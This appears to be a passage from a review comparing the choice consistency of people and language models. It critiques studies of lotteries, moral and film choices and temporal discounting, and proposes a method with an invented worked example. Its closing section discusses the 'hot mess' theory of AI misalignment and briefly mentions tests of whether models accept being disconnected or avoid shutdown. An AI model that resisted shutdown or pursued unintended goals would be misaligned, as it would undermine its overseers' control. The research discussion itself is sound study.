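The three methods gave conflicting results. Checking people's understanding gave no reason to call either pattern improvable. The tasks without risk suggested that both patterns were improvable, while the confidence ratings suggested instead that people who didn't show them had room to improve.

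Each method also had a weakness. In the tasks without risk, the checks on understanding missed a substantial share of the choices that could objectively have been improved. People often reported low confidence because they weren't sure they would win or were nearly indifferent, not because they thought they had chosen badly. Some people mistook the tasks without risk for gambles. When Bernheim and colleagues made the lack of risk clearer, or looked only at people who had understood it, both patterns became much weaker in those tasks but stayed strong in the real gambles.

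Nobody can yet say, then, what share of human inconsistency is error, even for the simple lotteries that researchers have studied most.

### Three uses of a human rate

The rate at which people choose inconsistently can be used to describe people, to set a minimum standard for an AI system, or to set an ideal for it to match. The same number may suit one of these purposes and not the others.

We don't need a theory of rationality to measure how often people choose inconsistently. In Spicer and colleagues' first experiment, participants changed their choice on 19% of repeats. If a model changes its choice on 5% of repeats with the same lotteries, it is more consistent than those people on that task, whether or not consistency is good. Anyone making this comparison has to show only that the tasks and scoring were the same and that the participants represent the people the claim is about.

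Using the human rate as a minimum standard requires a further argument that it is good enough for the job, because people have protections that a model may lack. Suppose a trader can take 15 cents from anyone each time they make a preference reversal. A person who catches on after three trades loses 45 cents, while a model that makes the same reversal in a million separate sessions loses $150,000. Even if their reversal rates were identical, only the person's would be tolerable. In a low-stakes task such as recommending films, though, a model could be less consistent than people without doing much harm.

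Anyone who treats the human rate of inconsistency as an ideal has to argue that it is worth copying. That is plausible for a model meant to simulate people, since a simulated shopper who never changed her mind would be a poor imitation. For a model meant to choose well, people's own revisions suggest aiming for a lower rate. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people who had accepted the smaller-menu rule broke it about 17% of the time, and their corrections would have brought that down to about 4%. In Bayle and colleagues' online experiment, corrections would have lowered the rate from 18% to about 14%. These figures are rough, and the corrected rates differ too much to set a target.

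The pattern of inconsistency matters as well as the rate. Sen's polite guest declines the last apple but takes one when there are two. A model that did the opposite would break the smaller-menu rule just as often, but politeness would not explain its choices.

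## Studies that gave people and language models the same choices

GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, chose more consistently than people in an early experiment that tested both. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked it to divide 100 points between two goods 25 times, with different prices each time. In the four versions of the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times at a temperature of 0, with a prompt that told the model to act as a human decision maker. They also recruited 347 people from a representative US sample and gave them instructions as similar as possible to the model's.

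Each set of 25 choices received a CCEI score, where 1 means the choices contain no costly conflict. The last two columns of the table come from variants of the task. In one, the prompt gave prices as "Y points buy one unit" instead of "one point buys X units". In the other, the model picked from a list of 11 ways to divide the points.

| Goods | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Runs with a score of 1 | GPT, prices reworded | GPT, list of 11 |
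|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 95 of 100 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 89 of 100 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 81 of 100 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 92 of 100 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

People's scores also fell in the two variants, but by less. All eight of the model's scores in the variants were below 0.918, the average that Chen and colleagues calculated from earlier human studies. Rewording the prices didn't change the budgets, so the model's near-perfect consistency depended on the format of the question.

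The model may have scored high in the original format by applying one rule to the numbers, without weighing the goods at all. Suppose one point buys three units of A or one unit of B, and someone divides her points in the same ratio, putting 75 on A and 25 on B. If she matches the ratio in this way at every price, she always maximizes √A + √B, so she gets a perfect score whatever A and B are. The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated for the model are very close to this in all four domains, with almost equal weight on the two goods (0.50 to 0.51) and an exponent of about a half (0.47 to 0.52). The estimates for people varied much more between domains. For example, people put a weight of 0.74 on their own money when the rest went to a stranger.

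Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cautions that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and suggests that richer tests would be more demanding. One reason is that, as Rose proved in 1958, any inconsistency with two goods shows up as a direct conflict between two choices, so the test can't detect a chooser whose only inconsistencies are cycles of three or more choices. The test also seems to have been easy for people, who scored well above the Dutch panel's 0.881 on the same number of choices, although the two studies also differed in their participants and in how they answered.

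The comparison is fairly close, since people and the model faced the same task and Chen and colleagues tested both on the variants. It supports the claim that GPT-3.5-Turbo was more consistent than Americans on two-good budgets in one format, but not that its choices were more consistent in general.

### Tversky's lotteries

The lotteries from human research on cycles are a harder test. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 five sets of five lotteries. Three sets came from Tversky's 1969 article and two from a 2014 study by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. The models chose between every pair of lotteries in each set, in both orders, in six formats (such as "7/24" or "29.17%") and with ten random seeds. They made 60,000 choices in total, each with a single-token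 answer.

Song and colleagues pooled the 20 answers to each pair within a format. They then tested whether weak stochastic transitivity or a mixture of transitive rankings fitted the answers better than a model with no restrictions. For each comparison they calculated a Bayes factor, the ratio of how well two models predict the data, and counted a failure when the unrestricted model predicted the data more than about three times as well. Of the 600 Bayes factors, 11 were failures. Of those 11, ten involved the mixture model, seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions.

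The untuned models may have looked more rational because they lacked preferences, which a model needs in order to fail this test. With both orders pooled, a model that always answers "Gamble 1" has an even split on every pair, which satisfies both requirements, just as coin flips do. Answers near 50% also favor the mixture model over weak stochastic transitivity, and the mixture model fitted the untuned models best.

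Song and colleagues tested no people. The nearest human figures come from Regenwetter and colleagues, who also collected 20 answers per pair and found significant violations of the mixture model in two of 54 tests (3.7%). The Llama models failed it in ten of 300 (3.3%). The two figures are not comparable, though, because one counts results significant at the 5% level and the other counts Bayes factors. One of the sets also seems to differ from the human original. In the published list, its third lottery has both a better chance and a bigger prize than the fourth and fifth, which makes those choices easy. (This may only be a misprint.)

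### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models, six of them intermediate training versions of other models, and ran a matching experiment with 360 Americans. Everyone chose between the same three pairs of lotteries:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or 3,500 for certain
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

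Each pair appeared once with gains and once with losses. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it saw the probabilities or a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. That made 324 questions per model, each asked ten times at a temperature of 1. Each person answered six questions.

The models fell into two groups, reasoning models and conversational models. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems, chose almost like someone who always maximizes the expected payoff. Among the leading commercial models, the correlation with that benchmark was between 0.86 and 1 for reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1. For people, it was 0.14. These correlations don't measure consistency, because someone who always takes the safer lottery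 will often depart from the benchmark without contradicting herself.

The results on order bear more directly on consistency. Swapping the options made almost no difference to the reasoning models but often changed the conversational models' answers, and people were much closer to the reasoning models. However, this comparison treats all 360 people as a single chooser. If half of them always took the first option and the other half the second, swapping the options would leave the overall percentages at 50%. The group would score as perfectly consistent even though every member had changed their answer, but a conversational model that always took the first option would get the worst possible score.

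Random sampling also lowers the scores of undecided models. If a model picks at random and ignores the order, its choice rates in the two orders will still differ by about 18 percentage points on average when each order is sampled ten times. But Ge and colleagues report that taking 50 samples barely changed the overall results, so noise probably isn't the main reason for the conversational models' low scores.

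Ge and colleagues' measure of framing has a more serious problem. It compares gains with losses, but winning 5,000 and losing 5,000 are different outcomes, not two descriptions of the same one. To get a perfect score, a chooser has to reverse her choice when gains become losses. Someone who prefers a certain gain of 3,500 to the gamble, and a certain loss of 3,500 to the gamble, scores zero on that pair, although she is being cautious both times. Someone who takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss, as prospect theory predicts, gets a perfect score. Ge and colleagues were surprised that people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, but this well-known human pattern earns a high score on their measure. The scores can't be compared with the rates for the disease problem.

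Asking for an explanation changed the conversational models' choices more than the reasoning models'. Most models came closest to maximizing the expected payoff when they gave a one-sentence explanation, rather than none or a mathematical one. Ge and colleagues didn't test people under all three conditions, so this result has no human comparison. Lists of past payoffs moved people's choices towards the expected-payoff benchmark and moved all the leading models' choices away from it.

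The study's best evidence is about why models differ. Ge and colleagues compared ordinary and reasoning versions of the same open models, including Qwen3-30B and Olmo 3 7B, and the reasoning version was closer to the benchmark each time. Tak and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they tested models on the axioms of expected utility theory, which include transitivity and independence. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but models that used additional reasoning tokens satisfied the axioms substantially more often.

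### Larger models with more human answers

Bini, Cong and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026). They gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta 16 questions from classic psychology experiments, and asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 0.5. Six questions were about preferences and ten were about beliefs, such as how much to conclude from a small sample. They classified each answer as rational, human-like (the most common irrational answer in earlier experiments), or neither.

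On the preference questions, newer and larger models gave fewer rational answers. Claude 3 Opus gave mostly human-like answers to four of the six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. The rise in human-like answers was statistically significant for newer models but not for larger ones. On the belief questions, newer and larger models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, compared with five for the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash and two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro.

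One of the preference questions tests framing. In the first scenario, the chooser receives $1,000 and then picks between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, she receives $2,000 and then picks between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, she ends up with $1,500 if she takes the certain option, and has an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000 if she gambles. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and the gamble in the second.

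Bini and colleagues tested only models and compared their answers with the majority answer in earlier experiments on people. This comparison doesn't account for how many people gave the majority answer. If 60% of people give an inconsistent answer and a model gives it 95% of the time, the model is less consistent than people, but its answers still count as human-like. The models also saw both scenarios in one prompt and were told to treat them separately, so a human comparison would need people who had seen both.

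### Model type, task or date

The kind of model probably explains most of the disagreement. None of the 12 models in Bini and colleagues' study was a reasoning model, so their results are best compared with those for Ge and colleagues' conversational models, which were also further from the rational benchmark and slightly more like people. Bini and colleagues also asked the models whether each answer came from intuition or analysis, and the answers labeled analytical were about 40% more likely to be rational. A model's report about its own reasoning isn't very reliable, but the result fits the idea that working through the problem matters.

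The task also matters, because the same 12 models became more rational on one set of questions and less rational on the other. The preference questions come from some of the most famous articles in psychology, and a larger model has probably been trained on more text about how people answer them. Ge and colleagues changed the numbers in their lotteries to make this less likely. In one test, Bini and colleagues gave the models a summary of prospect theory and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%, so the summary seems to have made the models more likely to copy human biases.

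Bini and colleagues suggest a different cause, that developers increasingly train large models on human feedback, which could make the models' preferences more like people's. Ge and colleagues' results give this little support. They tested Olmo 3 models before and after a stage of training on preferred and rejected answers, and saw no systematic change. But those models are fairly small, and they answered different questions from the ones Bini and colleagues used.

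The two teams also mean different things by "rational". In the question with $1,000 and $2,000, Bini and colleagues count only choosing the certain amount in both scenarios as rational, because they assume that a rational person dislikes risk. Taking the gamble both times is just as consistent, but they count it as neither rational nor human-like. Ge and colleagues' ideal chooser doesn't care about risk and would have no preference in either scenario. A cautious model could therefore do well in Bini and colleagues' study and badly in Ge and colleagues'.

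The reasoning models are also newer, so the effect of model type is hard to separate from that of release date. Release date can't be the whole explanation, because Ge and colleagues found the same split between two versions of a single open model. Running both sets of questions on one model, with reasoning switched on and off, would be a better test.

### Moral choices

The newest models in these studies are the five, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, that Wasson and colleagues tested on moral choices. They ran the tests between January and April 2026, with reasoning switched off. Each question presented two acts that violated different principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety.

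| Requirement | Sets of choices that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of transitive rankings | 13 of 60 |

GPT-5.2 did best, meeting these requirements in ten, six and five of its 12 sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash never met the second or third.

Reversing the order of the two acts altered 26 of 30 rankings. Each ranking depends on 21 pairs, so if changes were independent, changing about 9% of the pairwise judgments would be enough to alter that many rankings. Some changes were large, though. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second-least serious.

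The study has no human participants. Wasson and colleagues adapted their design from an experiment in which Regenwetter's group asked people to compare violations of the same seven principles, and they report that people's moral judgments in that experiment were transitive. The human data were pooled across questions, so comparing them with the table isn't fair. When Wasson and colleagues pooled the models' answers, four of the five models also met the first and third requirements, and they ranked physical harm worst and disloyalty least serious, as most people did.

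The standards of proof also differ. Wasson and colleagues had exact probabilities, so they could count even a tiny violation as a failure. Researchers who test people usually count a violation only if it is too large to attribute to chance. By Wasson and colleagues' standard, the students in Regenwetter and colleagues' study would have failed 18 of the 54 lottery tests instead of two.

### The age of the models

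All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

| Study | Newest models tested | New human participants | Source of the human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 347 | Same budgets, nearly the same instructions |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3 | None | Lotteries from earlier experiments |
| Bini and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3 | None | Majority answers in earlier experiments |
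| Ge and colleagues | GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 360 | Same lotteries, with people pooled |
| Wasson and colleagues | GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V3.2 | None | A similar experiment, with answers pooled |

The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo and for Bini and colleagues' models are mainly of historical interest. Of the five studies, only the one by Ge and colleagues tested reasoning models and people on the same choices, and it used just three pairs of lotteries.

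## How to compare an AI system's consistency with people's

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model chooses among lotteries more consistently than people do. She can find out in seven steps:

1. Name the inconsistency before collecting any answers. A model can switch less often than people and still cycle more often, so "more coherent" is too vague to test.
2. Give the model and the people the same items in the same words.
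3. Decide what counts as one chooser, and compare single answers with single answers or averages with averages.
4. Measure the switching rate first, on the pairs that make up the triples.
5. Work out how many cycles that much random error would produce. If every pair has the same error rate, this is half the switching rate.
6. Subtract the result from the observed cycle rate, and report the excess with a margin of error.
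7. Show how much people differ from one another, as well as their average.

Small changes in a question's wording can invalidate the comparison. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked four models to choose between films. The rankings were similar whether the question was which film the model preferred, which it liked more or which was closer to its taste, with correlations of about 0.85. When the question was which film it would recommend to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings was about 0.3. Researchers who ask people which film they like and a model which film it would recommend are therefore asking two different questions.

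Averaging a model's choices can also mislead, because it can produce a ranking that the model never follows. Wasson and colleagues averaged 12 sets of moral choices each from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, and no model's average ranking matched any of its 12 sets.

The timing of the repeats also matters for people, because their answers drift. If the repeats are a week apart but all three choices in a triple come within ten minutes, the switching rate will overstate the error within a triple. The time between repeats should be about the same as the time between choices in a triple.

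### A worked example

Suppose the researcher tests a model on 200 triples that share no pairs, and asks about each pair twice. She also recruits 50 people, who each answer 20 of the same triples in the same way. She gets these (invented) results:

| | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | 4% | 25% |
| Cycle rate | 8% | 13% |
| Cycles expected from error alone | 2% | 12.5% |
| Excess cycles | 6 points | 0.5 points |
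| 95% interval for the excess | 2 to 10 points | −2 to 3 points |

The model is steadier than people but also more systematically intransitive. It does better on both raw rates, yet random error can explain only a quarter of its cycles, compared with nearly all of the people's. Comparing only the cycle rates would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about transitivity.

The excess slightly understates the difference between preferences, because errors hide real cycles as well as creating false ones. Someone whose true preferences are cyclic makes a cycle only if she gets all three choices right or all three wrong. With a switching rate of s, the probability of this is 1 − 3s/2, which is 94% for the model and 62.5% for people. If c is the observed cycle rate, then

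share of triples with truly cyclic preferences = (c − s/2) / (1 − 2s)

This gives 6.5% for the model and 1% for people.

The intervals in the table treat every triple as independent, which makes them too narrow for people, because some people cycle more than others. If the 50 people's cycle rates had a standard deviation of 11 points, the margin of error on their average would be about 3 points instead of 2. To allow for this, the researcher can draw 50 people at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, recalculate the excess, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If the triples share pairs, the researcher should resample the items as well.

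An average excess of 0.5 points could mean that everyone has a small excess, or that one person has an excess of 25 points and the other 49 have none. The model is more intransitive than everyone in the first case, and more than everyone but one in the second. But with only 20 triples each, people's cycle rates would vary widely by chance, so the researcher would need to ask each person far more questions to rank the model among individuals.

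### When some pairs are harder than others

Halving the switching rate assumes that every pair has the same error rate. Suppose instead that the model ranks A above B above C in every triple and always chooses accordingly, except that in 24% of triples it chooses between A and C with equal probability. Its average switching rate is 4%, because one pair in three switches half the time in those triples. But half of those triples form a cycle, so the cycle rate is 12%. That is more than the 8% in the example, even though the model has no cyclic preferences.

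This pattern is unlikely because A and C should be the easiest pair to compare. If the model makes the fewest errors on that pair, its true excess is larger than 6 points.

To find out which pattern she has, the researcher needs to ask about each pair perhaps 20 times, estimate that pair's error rate, and calculate the expected cycles for each triple separately. If a model's more frequent answers to the pairs in a triple still form a cycle after many repeats, a single ranking with error rates below 50% can't explain the cycle. Answering 60 pairs 20 times each would take a person 1,200 choices, so with people the researcher may have to use fewer triples or assume that a pair that is hard for one person is hard for everyone.

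### Problems that arise only with models

At a temperature of 0, a model stops switching even if it has no real preference. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with a probability of 51%. At a temperature of 1, it switches on about 50% of repeats and cycles on about 25% of triples, as a coin flipper would, so it has no excess cycles. At 0, it always takes the slightly likelier option, so it never switches and always cycles. Lowering the temperature therefore raises the same model's excess from zero to 100 points.

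Researchers should therefore test the model at the temperature its users get, and report that setting. If the developer makes the token probabilities available, researchers can also use them to calculate the switching rate at a temperature of 1. When the prompt asks for a single digit, ignoring every token except the two valid answers changes the result little. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, those two answers together had at least 98% of the probability on average in every model.

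Starting a new conversation for each question removes a model's memory of its earlier answers. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had models play a game in which the highest-scoring move carried a penalty, such as being shut down. They asked each model each version of the question 50 times, always in a new conversation. A person would notice that much repetition, so researchers can at best hide the repeats among other questions and rely on the early rounds. To make the model's situation more like a person's, they can also ask it all the questions in one conversation, in the order a person saw them, and report this result beside the one from separate conversations.

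Position bias can make a model seem to be guessing. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small model, Qwen3-4B, either $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month payment could meet. The model mostly chose by position, and it picked the larger sum, which would arrive too late, 47% to 53% of the time.

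Position bias can also create excess cycles. If a researcher keeps the options in a fixed order when measuring switching but shuffles them when counting cycles, a model that always picks the first option will have a switching rate of zero and a cycle rate of 25%, all of which would count as excess. Researchers should measure switching and cycles under the same ordering rule, and report separately how often answers change when only the order changes. In eight of Wasson and colleagues' 30 comparisons, reversing the order changed whether any single ranking fitted the model's choices.

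People in experiments rarely refuse to choose, but models often do. If a model refuses 20% of questions at random, only 51% of triples have all three answers. Chawla and colleagues found that models refuse most in hard ethical cases, so leaving those choices out also makes the model look more consistent. A fair test gives people the same chance to decline and reports how often people and models do so. The researcher can then calculate the cycle rate twice, once without the incomplete triples and once with a coin flip in place of each refusal. If the two rates support different conclusions, the data are inconclusive.

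Finally, a model may have been trained on a famous test and its usual answers. Changing the numbers and names reduces this problem, but the published human rates then no longer apply, so people have to answer the new version too. It is better still to give both versions to both people and the model. If people are equally consistent on the two but the model is much more consistent on the famous one, the model probably learned that test during training.

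### A study of films

Jee and Shaw's main experiment had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, choose between pairs from a list of 200 films. Each model made 20,000 choices at a temperature of 0, with the two films in random order each time. The models' choices formed cycles in 3.8% to 12.7% of triples.

To judge these rates, Jee and Shaw simulated two choosers. One flipped a coin and cycled on 25% of triples. The other made noisy Bradley–Terry choices, using film strengths estimated from each AI model's own answers, and cycled on 16.1% to 19.9%. All eight AI models cycled less often than either simulated chooser. Jee and Shaw conclude that the AI models are more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

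That conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the models have fewer cycles than their own random error would produce. The noise in a Bradley–Terry simulation comes from a fitted curve, not from repeated questions. Jee and Shaw asked some questions ten times, and the models gave their usual answer 95.9% to 100% of the time. This implies a switching rate of at most about 8%, so error should produce cycles on no more than about 4% of triples. Three of the models never changed an answer, so by this measure random error explains none of their cycles.

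Another result suggests the opposite. The estimated strengths predicted new choices with an accuracy of 68.9% to 83.0%, which was 82% to 90% of the highest accuracy that the models' consistency allowed. For the least predictable model, that maximum must have been between 77% and 84%. Someone who picks their favorite 84% of the time on every pair would switch on 27% of repeats and, through error alone, cycle on about 13% of triples, which is more than any of the eight models did.

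The two estimates of error probably differ because the main experiment concentrated on closely matched films and shuffled their order. Repeating the pairs from the tested triples, in random order, would show which estimate is right.

The study measures each film's popularity by its average rating and number of votes on the film website IMDb, and it didn't ask people to choose between films. Average ratings can't form a cycle, because any list of numbers has an order. The results therefore can't show whether the models choose films more or less consistently than people.

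### A study of judging answers

*LFQA-HP-1M* measured how often models' judgments formed cycles when they chose the better of two answers to a question. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model made every comparison three times at temperature 0, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They don't compare these rates with the rates that error alone would produce.

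That matters here because the published rates may leave out triples in which the first two choices already rule out a cycle. These make up about two-thirds of all triples for a chooser with one ranking and few errors, so leaving them out roughly triples the chooser's cycle rate. If the published rates leave them out, verdicts changing on about 3%, 9% and 11% of repeats could account for all the cycles. If the rates include every triple, the verdicts would have to change on about 9%, 24% and 31% of repeats. The researchers ran each question three times, so those runs could supply the missing figures for how often verdicts changed.

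Their test for position bias has a similar gap. Swapping the two answers lowered Gemini's accuracy by only 2 points, but a much larger share of its verdicts could have changed. If 10% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 8% from wrong to right, accuracy would fall by 2 points even though 18% of verdicts had changed.

The dataset's 1.3 million human preferences can't be used to calculate a human cycle rate. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where the researchers infer that people preferred one reply to another if it got a higher score despite being posted later. As with the film ratings, scores always form a ranking, so the human cycle rate on these items would be zero however inconsistent the individual voters were. To measure a human cycle rate, the researchers would have to ask the same person to compare all three answers, two at a time.

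### A study of waiting for money

Rios-Sialer and colleagues make a claim about people as well as language models when they conclude that the models lack the "stable, coherent preference functions that characterize human temporal discounting." Temporal discounting is the way people value money less the longer they have to wait for it.

Researchers gave models a standard questionnaire by Kirby and colleagues. *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011) describes its 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Researchers estimate a discount rate, k, from the answers, so that a sum A received after D days is worth A/(1 + kD) today. Consistency is the share of the 27 answers that fit the estimated rate. The human figures come from Kirby and colleagues' own study, which compared people dependent on heroin with a control group.

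| Chooser | k | Value today of $100 in 30 days | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $93 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $95 | 93% |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.0016 | $95 | 93% |
| People, control group | 0.013 | $72 | 96% |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | $57 | 94% |

The models were much more patient than people, but only slightly less consistent. One answer out of 27 is 3.7 percentage points, so Claude and Gemini were about one answer less consistent than the control group. When the Qwen models played a heroin patient, they scored 85% and 89%. These figures are not switching rates, and a chooser who always waited for the larger sum could score 100% without weighing the options.

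Most of the evidence for instability comes from another test. For each of the 27 questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues raised or lowered the later sum until the model changed its answer, then calculated k from that point. k varied widely from question to question. Some of the choices show clearly bad judgment. For example, Qwen3-4B chose $31 now over $620 in a week when it wrote out its reasoning first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested didn't respond to delays and larger rewards in the expected way.

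Rios-Sialer and colleagues report no human results for this test, and people might look unstable on it too. Finding the right dollar amount between $31 and $620 takes about ten answers, each of which halves the range. Someone who errs on 15% of answers would answer all ten correctly only about 20% of the time, and an early mistake confines the rest of the search to the wrong half of the range. People should make fewer mistakes when one option is far better, so this calculation may exaggerate the problem, but nobody has measured it for this test.

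Rios-Sialer and colleagues also treat a model's reversal over one dollar as a sign of incoherence. In one case, Qwen3-4B took the money now when the later sum was $924 and waited when it was $925. A perfectly coherent chooser would also switch at some amount, because a search that narrows to one dollar always ends at a one-dollar difference. A different result on repeating the same search would be better evidence of instability. The researchers could run each search twice with both people and models and compare how often the results differ.

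## Whether more capable systems are less coherent

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models' values become more coherent as the models grow. The opposite claim, that smarter systems are less coherent, comes from *The Hot Mess Theory of AI Misalignment*, a 2023 blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. He doubted an assumption behind many arguments about the dangers of AI, that a very intelligent system would relentlessly pursue one goal, possibly one its developers never intended. His reason was that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet constantly undermine themselves. He ran a survey to find out whether others saw the same pattern.

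### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had a PhD or were working on one. Most had research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five people, including the one who had listed the organisms, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. None of the 14 knew the hypothesis.

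The instructions asked raters to judge coherence by how well "a single fixed utility function" could explain the entity's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior." Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters also considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

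People's place on this scale is therefore a judgment. Nobody counted how often a person, a crow or a company contradicted itself, and a rank can't be converted into a rate because it depends on what else is on the list. The raters agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and suggests another explanation, that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones but people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

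The measured rates of inconsistent choice offer little support for the survey. People with higher cognitive ability tend to choose slightly more consistently, and both business students and worms with 302 neurons violate regularity.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions with measurements of language models. (Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors.) They asked each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much the separate answers scatter around that average:

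error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same errors every time, and 1 if all the error comes from variation around a correct average answer. They associate bias with a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and variance with one that causes something like an industrial accident.

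Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p. Score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so that the target is 1 and the average answer is p. Then:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- incoherence = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

On a single yes-or-no question, then, incoherence is the same number as accuracy. The switching rate is 2p(1 − p), as usual.

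| Chance of a correct answer | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence | Switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The two measures rank the top three choosers in opposite orders. Someone who is right 90% of the time changes her answer far less often than someone who flips a coin, but her incoherence is higher because almost all of her few errors are departures from her usual answer.

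Over many questions, incoherence is no longer the same as accuracy. One student might always get 90 questions right and always get the same ten wrong, while another has a 90% chance on each of the 100. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the first has an incoherence of 0 and the second of 0.90. For single answers scored by squared error, the general formula is

incoherence = switching rate / (2 × error rate)

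A system can therefore become more "incoherent" while switching less often. If its error rate falls from 20% to 10% and its switching rate from 10% to 6%, its incoherence rises from 25% to 30%.

### How far the example carries over

The example applies exactly to each pass-or-fail check in Hägele and colleagues' coding test, where they score checks by squared error. It also applies to the Brier score, one of their measures for multiple-choice questions, which sums the squared errors over all the options. With more than two options, incoherence on one question no longer equals accuracy, but the general formula still holds for single answers.

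Hägele and colleagues' main measure for multiple-choice questions uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. They add a tiny amount to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. On the yes-or-no question, the chooser who is right 90% of the time has an incoherence of about 1.00 by this measure, and the coin flipper has 0.95. The order is the same as before, but the gap almost disappears. They also tried a measure that counts answers simply as right or wrong, but they don't calculate incoherence from it because its bias and variance don't add up to the total error over a set of questions.

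The example doesn't apply to their main results for commercial models on science questions, because those models gave a probability for each option instead of a single answer. A model that assigns 90% probability to the correct option every time has an incoherence of zero, since its answers never vary. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with ordinary answers and under all the measures.

### Harder questions and longer reasoning

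Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all since superseded. The models answered graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions and questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. They also tried to fix bugs in real software. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they also changed the example questions at the start of the prompt, so the variance includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as switching between answers to the same prompt.

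The researchers sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned on average, or by how many actions it took on the software bugs. Incoherence rose with length in every setting. Accuracy generally fell as reasoning got longer, so the questions that took more reasoning were mostly harder. By the general formula, a model whose incoherence and error rate both rise must also be switching more. This resembles the finding that people switch more on hard lottery choices.

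For each question, Hägele and colleagues also split the answers into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy was similar in both groups, but the answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent. Both groups covered the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap.

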